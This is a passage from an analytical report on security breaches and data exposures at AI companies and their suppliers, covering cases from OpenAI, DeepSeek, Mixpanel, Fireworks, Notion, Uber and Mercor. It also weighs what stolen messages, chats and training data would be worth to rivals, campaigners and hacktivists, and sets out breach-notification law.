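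OpenAI has never disputed that the breach happened. It did not immediately comment to Reuters (Dey and Timsina, 2024, *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports*), and ITPro described the breach as unconfirmed. But spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company had addressed the incident and shared it with the board. OpenAI also told Jackson (2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*) that it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue". It did not say in either statement what the issue was.

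The public still doesn't know how the hacker got in, how long they stayed, how many posts they copied, whether they passed them to anyone or why they did it. No leak of the posts has come to light, so on the evidence so far this was a data theft and not a hack-and-leak operation. The public did not hear of the breach for about 15 months, during which a hacktivist could have embarrassed OpenAI simply by announcing it. The hacker's silence suggests that they wanted something else, such as money, technical knowledge or the satisfaction of getting in. They may also have planned to publish the posts and then lost their nerve, or decided that the technical discussions were too dull to leak.

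### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he said he had written an internal memo in 2023 calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He said he showed it to some colleagues and a couple of the company's leaders, then sent it to a couple of board members after a "major security incident" a few weeks later. By his account, the human resources department then gave him a formal warning, and someone there told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party.

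OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024 and told employees that he had leaked information. According to him, the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he pressed OpenAI to say what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do anything a human mind can) by 2027 or 2028. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reported his denial that the document was sensitive. Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, repeated a more serious accusation from the news site The Information that Aschenbrenner had leaked to journalists.

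Aschenbrenner also said OpenAI told him that it dismissed him, rather than warning him again, because of the earlier warning over the memo. OpenAI denies this. Bourgeois said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security, including of this incident, which she said the company had dealt with before he joined.

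The dates given by OpenAI and Aschenbrenner conflict with Morris's account that the forum breach led Aschenbrenner to send his memo to the board. OpenAI told its staff about the breach in April 2023, but Aschenbrenner said he joined when the superalignment team had just started, which was that summer. If OpenAI's date is right, the incident that came weeks after his memo cannot have been the forum breach. A correction to Patel's transcript says an item it once linked was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant, but does not name the right one. Either there was another serious incident that OpenAI has not made public, or someone has the order of events wrong. The memo is therefore good evidence that an insider thought OpenAI's security was poor, but weak evidence about the forum breach.

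Aschenbrenner said he turned down equity worth close to a million dollars because he would have had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to get it. His refusal makes his sincerity easier to believe, but it doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed him.

### What employees write to one another

Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal also shows how revealing an archive of workplace messages can be. He said that OpenAI went through everything he had written on its systems and held against him a private message he had sent to a friendly colleague five or six months earlier. OpenAI was searching its own records, but if a hacker published a company's whole chat archive, any stranger could search it the same way for any employee's name.

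Messages differ from other assets in mixing several kinds of content, which are useful to different people for different lengths of time.

| What messages contain | Example | Who could use it | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design details | Why a change to training worked | Rival developers with enough chips | Weeks to years |
| Candid opinions | Doubts about a colleague or a launch | Journalists, campaigners, opponents in court | A decade or more |
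| Plans | The size and date of a new computing cluster | Rivals, investors | Until the company announces them |
| Personal matters | An illness, a pay dispute | Harassers, blackmailers | As long as the person can be hurt by it |
| Passwords | A login shared to save time | Any intruder | Until someone changes them |

Stolen messages can also lead to further break-ins because they may include login credentials, as the data NullBulge stole from Disney did. One conversation can contain all five kinds of content, so a company can't easily restrict access to only the sensitive parts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that companies ban staff from sending sensitive insights over insecure channels and share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. To defend against organised criminals and insiders, they also recommend formal compartments, with lists of who may access each one.

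### Whether stolen discussion can matter as much as stolen weights

About two months after leaving OpenAI, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the future of AI. Fortune (2025) called it a viral manifesto and reported that he had turned it into the investment thesis for a hedge fund. Its chapter on security, *Lock Down the Labs* (2024), made the first prominent case for protecting algorithmic secrets ahead of weights. Aschenbrenner thought that stealing the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, would not help China much, but he believed the leading companies were already inventing the methods behind far more capable systems. If they could keep those methods secret, he wrote, the advantage could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power.

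Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times in 2024 that her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm if others obtained it, but that it might speed up a bad actor's work later.

Aschenbrenner's argument applies to a staff forum only if the messages contain algorithmic insights that other people can use and that are still valuable when those people get them.

Messages almost certainly contain algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that these insights exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so a company cannot gather them on a few guarded servers as it can with model weights. Some are too big to post in a forum, such as a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code, but many are short. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its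 answers. Anyone who had learned the core technique before its publication could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that a secret could be just a couple of lines of code. In the 2023 breach, the hacker got design details from discussions alone, but nobody has said publicly whether the posts explained complete methods or only mentioned them.

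It is less clear that other people could use the insights. Stolen weights are ready to run, but someone who steals an insight has to train a model with it, which takes chips, data and skilled engineers. A hacktivist would have none of these on the necessary scale and could only pass the insight on. Publishing it would give it to every developer at once, and those with the most chips could do the most with it.

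Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much a company's own methods matter. They compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and estimated how much of the difference came from training computing power, progress shared by the whole field, and each developer's own efficiency. For the highest-scoring models, computing power explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The computing power used to train the top model rose about 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase.

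Their results also suggest that knowing a company's methods does not guarantee using them well. Even after allowing for the developer and the release date, they found that models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their computing power as models at the 10th. Some of that gap comes from specialised models and quirks of the test. Still, developers presumably knew their own methods and got very uneven results from them. The researchers also count good datasets and engineering skill as part of a company's "secret sauce", and a thief cannot get those from a chat archive.

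For smaller models, by contrast, the computing power that major developers needed to reach a modest score on the test fell about 50-fold, and company-specific methods contributed about as much to this as shared progress did. A leak of such methods would therefore help people building small, cheap models more than it would help a company trying to overtake OpenAI. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who worry about this kind of spread, note that techniques for improving a model after its main training are fairly cheap, so a small team could use them to make a publicly available model much more capable. Of the ways that a leaked discussion could contribute to serious harm, this one needs the fewest resources.

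How long an insight stays valuable depends on how soon others would have found it on their own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result by roughly a factor of three each year. At that rate, a tenfold advantage equals about two years of progress and a hundredfold advantage about four. Aschenbrenner's estimate therefore holds only if rivals would otherwise be two to four years behind on methods.

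The evidence since then points to shorter gaps. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that after OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers built similar models within months, some with several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. The AI policy researcher Shayne Longpre told Fast Company Middle East that the best models with freely available weights trail the best closed ones by about three to six months. If that whole delay came from missing methods, learning them all would be worth the same as having 1.3 to 1.7 times the computing power, far less than Aschenbrenner's factor of 10.

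Epoch AI doubts that copying methods can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, which is roughly what many Chinese companies and developers of open models face. Even a company that understood a rival's new method at once would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the rival kept advancing. Epoch AI calls its evidence limited and does not rule out a big breakthrough changing this.

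Aschenbrenner also wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets and that researchers talked about them at parties in San Francisco. A leaked forum would have added less if those secrets were already circulating freely. He argued that a company could still protect its secrets, because only a few dozen people need the full details of any one breakthrough and the company could vet and monitor them. He cited trading firms, which keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. A leak would do the most damage to a company that had otherwise kept its secrets well.

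It is also hard to prove that an insight has passed from one company to another. Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued OpenAI over confidential information that former xAI employees had allegedly brought to OpenAI. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that the judge dismissed the suit because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information.

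Reasoning models come close to the kind of breakthrough Aschenbrenner had in mind, since he expected the next advances to come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Rivals copied them quickly, which counts against his view, but they started after OpenAI had shown publicly that the approach worked. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first one did. A leaked message could tell rivals that a new method works months before its release. The most valuable discussions to steal are therefore about unannounced methods that rivals could use with the chips they already have.

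Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025, and AI companies have since used their own models more in research. If those models find improvements faster than people did, each stolen insight will be worth more at first but will go out of date sooner.

### The messages released in Musk v. OpenAI

Candid opinions stay sensitive longer than technical secrets, as the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI showed. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and gave it $38 million in its first years. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman's deputy of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. He sued in 2024, and both sides then published private messages up to nine years old.

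OpenAI released several of Musk's emails on its website in March 2024. In a 2016 exchange, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building powerful AI, and Musk agreed. OpenAI used this to argue that he had accepted early on that it would not share all its research. Musk's lawyers later filed more emails, including one from 2017 in which Sutskever warned Musk that a proposed restructuring could give him absolute control over the technology. Sutskever also questioned Altman's motives for wanting to be chief executive. In the months before the trial, the court unsealed private notes by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman had written in 2017 that if the founders said they were committed to the nonprofit and changed its structure three months later, the statement would have been a lie.

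Musk's side treated Brockman's notes as an admission. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted them selectively, and it published more of the surrounding text. The documents were real, but readers could come away with opposite impressions depending on which passages they saw.

The three-week trial in Oakland, California, ended on 18 May 2026 without a decision on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission. After two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gives the time limit as three years. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Old messages can help show when somebody knew something, so they may have counted against Musk on this point. The jurors gave no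 reasons, so nobody can say which ones did.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to The Decoder (2026). Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) reports that by mid-August he had asked for a separate final judgment, which would let him appeal at once, but the judge had not issued one and he had not filed notice of an appeal. OpenAI's counterclaims and Musk's claims that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition were still going ahead, while a mediator tried to settle the whole dispute.

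The public learned a good deal from the messages about how the founders distrusted one another, but Musk did not win his case. The messages are an incomplete guide to what a hacktivist would leak, because lawyers chose them. Each side searched for the passages most damaging to the other, so the published emails were far more interesting than a typical week of office chat. The court also required messages to be relevant to the dispute, let either side supply missing context or challenge a forgery, and could keep trade secrets and personal details sealed.

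A bulk dump has none of these protections. It would expose the messages and personal affairs of hundreds of employees who had no part in any dispute, and nobody would have to vouch that the files were genuine and complete. A hacktivist could spare those employees by publishing only selected messages, but readers would have to trust the selection. OpenAI could answer Musk by publishing more of Brockman's notes because it had the originals. It could do the same after a leak, but only by making more of its private messages public.

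## Exposed databases and customer records

Customers have more to lose from a leak of a company's databases than from a leak of its staff messages, which mostly hurts employees. AI companies have accidentally left some databases open to the internet, and thieves have stolen others from suppliers.

### What Wiz found at DeepSeek

After DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with its reasoning model R1, released on 20 January 2025, the cloud security firm Wiz checked how well the company protected its systems. Wiz reported on 29 January that its researchers had taken only minutes to find a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password.

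The researchers first mapped about 30 of DeepSeek's public web addresses. Most led to harmless pages, such as the chatbot and the developer documentation. The rest led to a database containing a log, or running record of software activity. The log had more than a million entries, the earliest from 6 January. It held users' chats in plain text, details of DeepSeek's internal systems, and API keys, which are passwords that programs use to access other programs. Wiz did not say whose keys they were.

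Visitors had full control over the database, which would normally let them change and delete records as well as read them. Wiz thought an attacker might also have been able to move further into DeepSeek's systems and, depending on the server's settings, copy passwords and files from it, but it tested neither possibility. Its researchers stopped after listing what the database contained because they considered anything more intrusive unethical. They told DeepSeek, which promptly secured the database.

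Nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether someone else copied the log first. Wiz used ordinary methods and needed only minutes, so others could have done the same. If the entries averaged a kilobyte each, the whole log was about a gigabyte, which would take 80 seconds to download over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. TechTarget's *Wiz reveals DeepSeek database exposed API keys, chat history* noted that earlier the same week DeepSeek had blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" for disrupting its services, including new user registration, but nothing public connects those attacks with the database.

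It is also unclear how long the database was open. The log covered a little over three weeks at most, but DeepSeek could have exposed it on the last of those days, or much earlier if it routinely deleted old entries. The number of people affected is also unknown, because a single chat message can produce several log entries and many entries may have had nothing to do with chats. Fortune (2025) called the find a massive data exposure, which is a fair description of what was accessible, but nobody has measured how much of the data outsiders obtained.

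Wiz sells protection against this kind of mistake, so it had a commercial reason to emphasize the danger. Still, it is hard to dispute its general point that the real dangers of AI services often come from basic failures such as an open database, while public discussion focuses on futuristic threats.

### Middlemen that keep their own copies

Companies have continued to leave data exposed online. On 2 August 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews found that 302.ai had left a store of files open on Microsoft's cloud. The service, developed by the Hong Kong company Univerads Technology, gives customers access to many companies' models through one account. Cybernews reported in *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* that the store held 17.6 million files totalling 22.72 terabytes.

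Copying the whole store at 100 megabits a second would take three weeks. But images, video and audio made up about 22.3 terabytes of it, and much of that was probably AI-generated pictures and clips of little interest to anyone else. The rest, including more than 144,000 chat logs, would take around ten hours. The logs recorded users' prompts and the model's answers, with times and costs. Some contained birth dates, home addresses and contact details that users had apparently supplied. The store also held documents that people seem to have uploaded for a model to analyse, and over 26,000 compressed archives of conversations.

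Cybernews reported the open store to the company on 11 August and saw on 8 September that it was closed. The store had stayed open for more than five weeks after the researchers found it, and for up to four weeks after they reported it. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* credited the company with a prompt response, which seems generous. Cybernews had no evidence that anyone malicious had copied the files, but outsiders rarely would. The company could check its own access records, if it kept any, but it did not reply to Cybernews' questions.

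A larger exposure had come to light at the start of the year in Chat & Ask AI, a mobile app from the Turkish company Codeway that passes users' questions to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A researcher who goes by Harry found that a wrong database setting gave him access to about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. He confirmed the scale by analysing a sample of more than a million messages from about 60,000 people, according to Fox News' *Millions of AI chat messages exposed in app data leak*. Harry told Codeway on 20 January 2026, and the company fixed the fault in all its apps within hours, as Xakep's *Приватные чаты пользователей приложения Chat & Ask AI попали в открытый доступ* (2026) reported, citing 404 Media.

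Neither case involved an intrusion at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Their models had answered many of the questions, but the middlemen had stored the conversations. A model maker can protect its own copy of a chat perfectly and still have no control over the copy an app keeps.

Harry also built a tool to check for the same fault automatically. According to Xakep, he found it in 103 of 200 iPhone apps. It is unclear how he picked the 200, so the true rate across all apps could be much lower. Dan Guido, who runs the security company Trail of Bits, said his firm had used Claude to build a similar scanner in 30 minutes. An activist could presumably do the same, but an automatic search finds whichever companies have been careless and may turn up nothing on the one the activist wants to embarrass.

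### The theft of OpenAI's user list from Mixpanel

A hacktivist who wants a company's customer records may have more success attacking its suppliers. OpenAI used the analytics firm Mixpanel to study how people used the website where developers manage their access to its models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025), attackers broke into Mixpanel in November 2025 by sending a deceptive text message and stole data, including some about OpenAI's users.

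According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data the attackers took may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browsers, operating systems, referring websites and account IDs. The attackers did not get chats, requests to the models, passwords, API keys or payment details. OpenAI did not give a motive or say how many people were affected.

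Mixpanel noticed the intrusion on 8 or 9 November (accounts differ) and told OpenAI that it was investigating. Mixpanel gave OpenAI a copy of the stolen data on 25 November. OpenAI published its notice the next day, began writing to the affected organisations and users, and stopped using Mixpanel. Jake Moore of the security company ESET praised the speed and openness of this response in ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*.

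The first version of OpenAI's notice described the affected people as API users, and ITPro reported OpenAI's assurance that the breach did not affect general ChatGPT users. On 19 December OpenAI corrected this, adding a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help requests or logged in to the developer site. It said these people had received their notices at the same time as the other affected users. If so, the correction mattered mainly to the public, who had been reading an inaccurate account for three weeks.

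Moore called the data low-sensitivity but pointed out that a name, an email address and a rough location help a criminal write a convincing fake message. The attackers had used a fake message to get into Mixpanel.

### Fireworks AI, Notion and Uber

Fireworks AI runs openly available AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. Hackers broke in twice in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company discovered the first intrusion on 6 October and traced it to a well-known criminal group that was after money. On 24 October an intruder reached Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider that hosted them. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, reports that tens of thousands of files were stolen in the second break-in.

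Fireworks said the criminals were mainly looking for login credentials that would let them use AI models at someone else's expense and sell that access to others. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, after large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The criminals may have taken customer data only incidentally. UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers* states that no known group has publicly claimed the theft, as a hacktivist would have done.

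Two customers' notices show how differently a company can describe such a loss. Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents, had used Fireworks to sort its users' conversations with its AI assistant into categories, so that managers could see how their teams used it. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives a dated account:

| Date in November 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
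| 2 | Fireworks tells Notion that hackers reached a small set of data, which turns out to be artificial test data |
| 3 | Notion disconnects its systems from Fireworks |
| 4 | Notion deletes all its data held by Fireworks |
| 6 | Fireworks tells Notion that hackers may have reached customer data |
| 8 | Fireworks confirms the final set, which includes chat transcripts |
| 9 | Notion contacts the affected customers |

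Cutting the connection and deleting the data could only prevent further theft. Sixteen days after the later break-in, customers learned that their transcripts had been exposed. Notion said the breach affected fewer than 1 per cent of its workspaces, the shared areas that customers set up, but did not say how many people were affected. Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) reports that, according to Notion, Fireworks had promised by contract not to keep Notion's data. Nobody has publicly explained why the transcripts were there.

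The hackers also stole the names, addresses, birth dates and driver's licence numbers of drivers for Uber, the other customer. Uber had set up alerts for unauthorised access to its area at Fireworks, but the hackers used Fireworks' own internal credentials and the alerts did not go off. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October. According to Gil's *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers' Data Through an AI Startup*, Uber established on 13 October that the hackers had reached drivers' information, and its letter to the drivers was dated 10 November. Uber offered free credit monitoring and said it had seen no misuse of the data.

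Uber did not volunteer a national total of people affected by its data breach. Gil added up the notices for three states and got at least 7,870 people. Uber then reported a total of 149,346, about 19 times as many, in an Oregon filing required by state law. *Uber Data Breach Impacts 150,000 People* (Arghire, 2026) reported the rounded number.

Fireworks also expanded its account of the breach. It first said it had found no evidence of access to customers' datasets, personal information or models. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* reports that Fireworks later said billing information had been accessed, along with datasets and incomplete models for a limited set of accounts. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) covers the notice Fireworks sent customers on 9 November. An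 early statement that nothing important is missing usually describes what investigators have found so far, and Fireworks made its first statement before the investigation was finished.

### Why a conversation reveals more than an account

A company knows which account details it holds, such as email addresses and payment methods, but a chat can contain anything the user types. People asked Chat & Ask AI about suicide, how to make drugs and how to hack other apps. Fox News notes that many people treat a chatbot as a private journal or therapist and tell it things they would not say aloud.

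The damage also lasts longer. Someone whose card number leaks can get a new card, but nobody can make a leaked conversation about an affair or an abortion private again. A chat may also describe people who never used the service, as when a manager pastes in a colleague's appraisal for help rewriting it. Those people have no account, so the company has no obvious way to warn them.

Businesses make such exposures worse by using chatbots to serve their own customers. The files that 302.ai left open included customer-support conversations from a prominent manufacturer of sex dolls. Those customers may never have heard of 302.ai and could not have known that it was keeping their messages.

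Notion described most of its stolen transcripts as "unattributable", meaning they carried no label for the writer or the workspace. This gives people some protection, because someone with a million unlabelled chats cannot simply search for a neighbour's name and read everything that neighbour wrote. But the text of a message may still identify its writer.

A few ordinary details are often enough to identify someone. Suppose a person mentions living in a town of 20,000 people, working as a nurse and having recently divorced. If one resident in 100 is a nurse, that leaves 200 people. If one in 20 of those has recently divorced, 10 remain, and the person's age will probably single out one. This assumes the details are independent of one another, which is only roughly true. A program that deletes names would leave all of these details in place.

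In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, replacing each username with a number. Reporters traced one of those numbers to a woman in Georgia through her searches. Her queries were only a few words long. People often write much longer messages to chatbots, which may make the writer easier to identify.

People also paste passwords and keys into messages. Notion advised affected customers to treat the data as exposed and to replace any credentials they had entered. According to Infobae, on 11 November Notion cancelled the keys to its own service that it had found in messages. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) reported a few days later that keys to other companies' services were also exposed. These are harder to deal with because Notion cannot cancel a key that another company issued, and an unlabelled key still works for whoever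 finds it.

### Whom a company must tell

How the law treats a data theft depends on the kind of data, the people it describes and the company that held it, not on whether the thief wanted money or to make a political point. The three sets of rules that matter most to the large AI companies are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), US state breach laws, and the disclosure rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted for listed companies in 2023.

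| Rule | What sets it off | Whom to tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, for the company responsible for the data | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The data protection regulator | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible |
| GDPR, for the same company | A breach likely to put people at high risk | The people affected | Without undue delay |
| GDPR, for a supplier | A breach of personal data that it handles for someone else | The company that hired it | Without undue delay |
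| California's breach law | An unauthorised person acquires certain listed kinds of data | Affected residents, and the attorney general if there are more than 500 | 30 days after discovery for residents, with some exceptions |
| SEC rule | An incident that the company judges material to investors | The public, through a filing | Four business days after that judgment |

Under the GDPR, personal data means any information about a person who can be identified, so it covers email addresses and chats that reveal who wrote them. The law also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people there. A company that fails to give notice of a breach can be fined up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. European regulators treat a company as aware of a breach at its supplier once the supplier has told it, so a slow supplier delays the start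 of its customers' notification deadline. Mixpanel took 16 days to give OpenAI the stolen data.

American state laws are narrower, and most cover only listed types of data. California's list includes a name combined with a social security number, a driver's licence number or medical information, and a username or email address combined with its password. Uber's drivers were clearly covered. The Mixpanel data, which had names and email addresses but no passwords, would fall outside most such lists, but OpenAI still notified everyone affected. A chat in which someone describes their depression without giving their name would generally fall outside them too.

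The state laws also differ on when an exposed database counts as a breach. California's requires that an unauthorised person acquired the data, while New York's also covers unauthorised access. Where the law requires acquisition, a company can benefit from keeping no access logs, because it may then have no evidence that anyone took the data. If a hacktivist published the files, the company would have that evidence and would have to notify people it might otherwise never have told.

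One breach can create notification duties at several companies. The supplier tells its customer, which may have to tell its own customers, and some of those may be businesses with customers to warn. Companies whose staff have pasted business data into a public chatbot can also have notification duties. *Public AI App Data Exposure* (Jungco, 2026) includes assessing these duties among the steps such companies should take after an exposure.

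Listed companies must tell investors about an incident if it is material, meaning that a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important, whether or not it involved personal data. The four days run from the company's decision that the incident is material, which it must make without unreasonable delay. The US attorney general can postpone disclosure to protect national security or public safety. The rule covers systems a company uses as well as those it owns, so a break-in at a supplier can count. Listed companies must also describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks.

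Anthropic came under these rules when it went public in November 2026. If OpenAI had been listed in 2023, when it kept quiet about a theft from its staff forum, it would have had to decide whether the loss of technical secrets was material, and a later leak could have shown investors that it decided wrongly. Small thefts of customer records would often not be material at a company of Anthropic's size. Based on Anthropic's description, the records that the start-up Cathedral accessed in October, before the share sale, probably would not have met the threshold.

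Attackers have already tried to use this rule against a victim. In November 2023 the ransomware gang ALPHV complained to the SEC that the software company MeridianLink had failed to disclose the gang's attack on it. The complaint was premature because the new rule had not yet taken effect, but an activist could file a similar one while the rule is in force.

### What a hacktivist would gain

Exposed customer records mainly show that an AI company protected them poorly, and a hacktivist can prove that without publishing them. Wiz embarrassed DeepSeek internationally by describing its exposed database and reporting it to the company, and Cybernews did much the same with 302.ai. The press quoted some of the Chat & Ask AI messages without naming the people who wrote them. In each case, readers learned what had gone wrong while most of the data stayed private.

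An activist might argue that outsiders need proof of a breach because companies play breaches down. Fireworks' first statement was wrong about what the hackers had reached, and outsiders could not check it. Proof also matters because some claims of stolen data are false. Pyykonen (2026) wrote in *Security update (July ‘26)* that a supposed set of Notion data on offer that June was fabricated. But a journalist or regulator can verify a claim from a small sample, and can ask the people in it whether their records are real. Publishing the remaining millions of records would add nothing to the proof and would harm the people whose data it was, which is an ethical problem as well as a tactical one.

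Some records could reveal failings worse than carelessness. For example, a log containing year-old chats would show that a company had broken a promise to delete them after a month. The Notion transcripts raise the question of whether Fireworks broke its contract, which Notion says barred it from keeping them. Chat logs also contain the model's answers, so they could reveal how often it gave dangerous replies to people in distress. The company would find that hard to dismiss, and campaigners could make the case with counts and a few disguised examples. A list of business customers that included an agency with a secret contract might interest opponents of military or police uses of AI, and might embarrass the agency as much as the AI company.

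Exposures can also involve material that contains no customer data, such as the store of unpublished drafts that Anthropic left open. An activist could publish such material without doing the same harm to bystanders.

Customer records from a supplier are also less useful to a campaigner because the AI company can blame the supplier. OpenAI wrote that the Mixpanel incident "was not a breach of OpenAI's systems", and Notion said nearly the same about Fireworks. Both statements were true, but they left out that OpenAI and Notion had chosen those suppliers and sent them the data. A reader skimming the news could easily conclude that Mixpanel and Fireworks were the careless ones. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel altogether, and Notion stopped running models through Fireworks.

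## Training data and the companies that supply it

Some suppliers help make an AI company's models, so they have copies of material that the company hides from its competitors. People call nearly all of this material training data, but the term covers three things that differ greatly in size, secrecy and usefulness to a leaker.

Raw collections are the huge bodies of text, images, audio and video that a model first learns from. Developers gather most of this material from websites, books, code and video platforms. Post-training datasets are far smaller, and experts often write them to order. Records about the data include lists of the books or websites a developer copied, staff messages about how to collect data, guidelines for grading a model's answers, and files on the graders.

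### Who would want each kind

ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes how a developer might use post-training data to improve a model's PowerPoint slides. The developer buys a copy of the program in which the model can practise, known as a reinforcement-learning environment. It also buys a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring each attempt, which the supplier hires consultants or designers to write. Training rewards the attempts that score well, and the slides gradually improve. For programming, suppliers buy companies' code along with its history of bugs and repairs, and the model practises on the versions that still have the bugs.

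| Material | Rough size | Use to a rival | Use to a copyright owner | Use to a campaigner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw collections | Terabytes to petabytes | Low, since rivals can gather much of the same material | High, but only for finding one's own work in them | Low, because nobody could read them |
| Post-training tasks and answers | Megabytes to gigabytes | High for some months | Some, if a supplier reused other people's documents | Moderate |
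| Source lists and messages about them | Kilobytes to gigabytes | Low to moderate | Very high | Very high |
| Grading guidelines | A few pages to a few hundred | High | Low | High, if they cover contested subjects |
| Contractor files | Gigabytes, or terabytes with video | Low | None | Some, on pay and working conditions |

These sizes and ratings are rough judgements. Grading guidelines rate highly for rivals because a rival that steals them can hire people to write as many new tasks as its budget allows, rather than being limited to the tasks it stole. Campaigners might want the guidelines as evidence of bias. An instruction to mark down answers that criticise a particular government, for example, would be easy to quote and hard for the company to defend.

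ChinaTalk attributes all the improvement between releases in the same model generation, such as Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, to post-training. Even if that is only mostly true, rivals have good reason to want post-training data, but they can buy similar data legally. ChinaTalk found at least nine American companies selling to Chinese AI developers, including Mercor. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, though nobody has estimated how much of this is spent on reinforcement-learning environments.

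Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year and is seeking Chinese model developers as clients, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. The founders of two competitors, Micro1 and Scale AI, criticised it for selling to Chinese customers, and its chief executive denied that it was helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. A leak would therefore give a well-funded rival mainly what a supplier refuses to sell, such as tasks made only for one customer, or signs of which skills that customer is working on. A small developer without $100 million to spend would gain more from a leak.

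### The poisoned software that reached Mercor

Mercor, founded in San Francisco in 2023, recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other experts to write and grade material for AI developers. Its customers have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so a break-in at Mercor could expose several competitors at once. Investors valued it at $10 billion in October 2025.

The March 2026 break-in at Mercor began when a hacking group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. Through Trivy, the group obtained the login of someone who maintained LiteLLM, free software that programmers use to connect their applications to AI services. The group then published two versions of LiteLLM containing hidden code that collected passwords and keys from any computer that installed them. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack because the victims install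 the malicious code themselves as part of software they trust.

The poisoned versions were online for about 40 minutes, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). People and automated systems download LiteLLM 97 million times a month, or about 90,000 times every 40 minutes on average. Not all of those downloads would have fetched a poisoned version, but Mercor described itself as one of thousands of companies affected.

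Accounts disagree about the date. The Next Web and one of the first lawsuits give 27 March, but LiteLLM gave 24 March, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Mercor told affected experts in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent in June, that the intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March.

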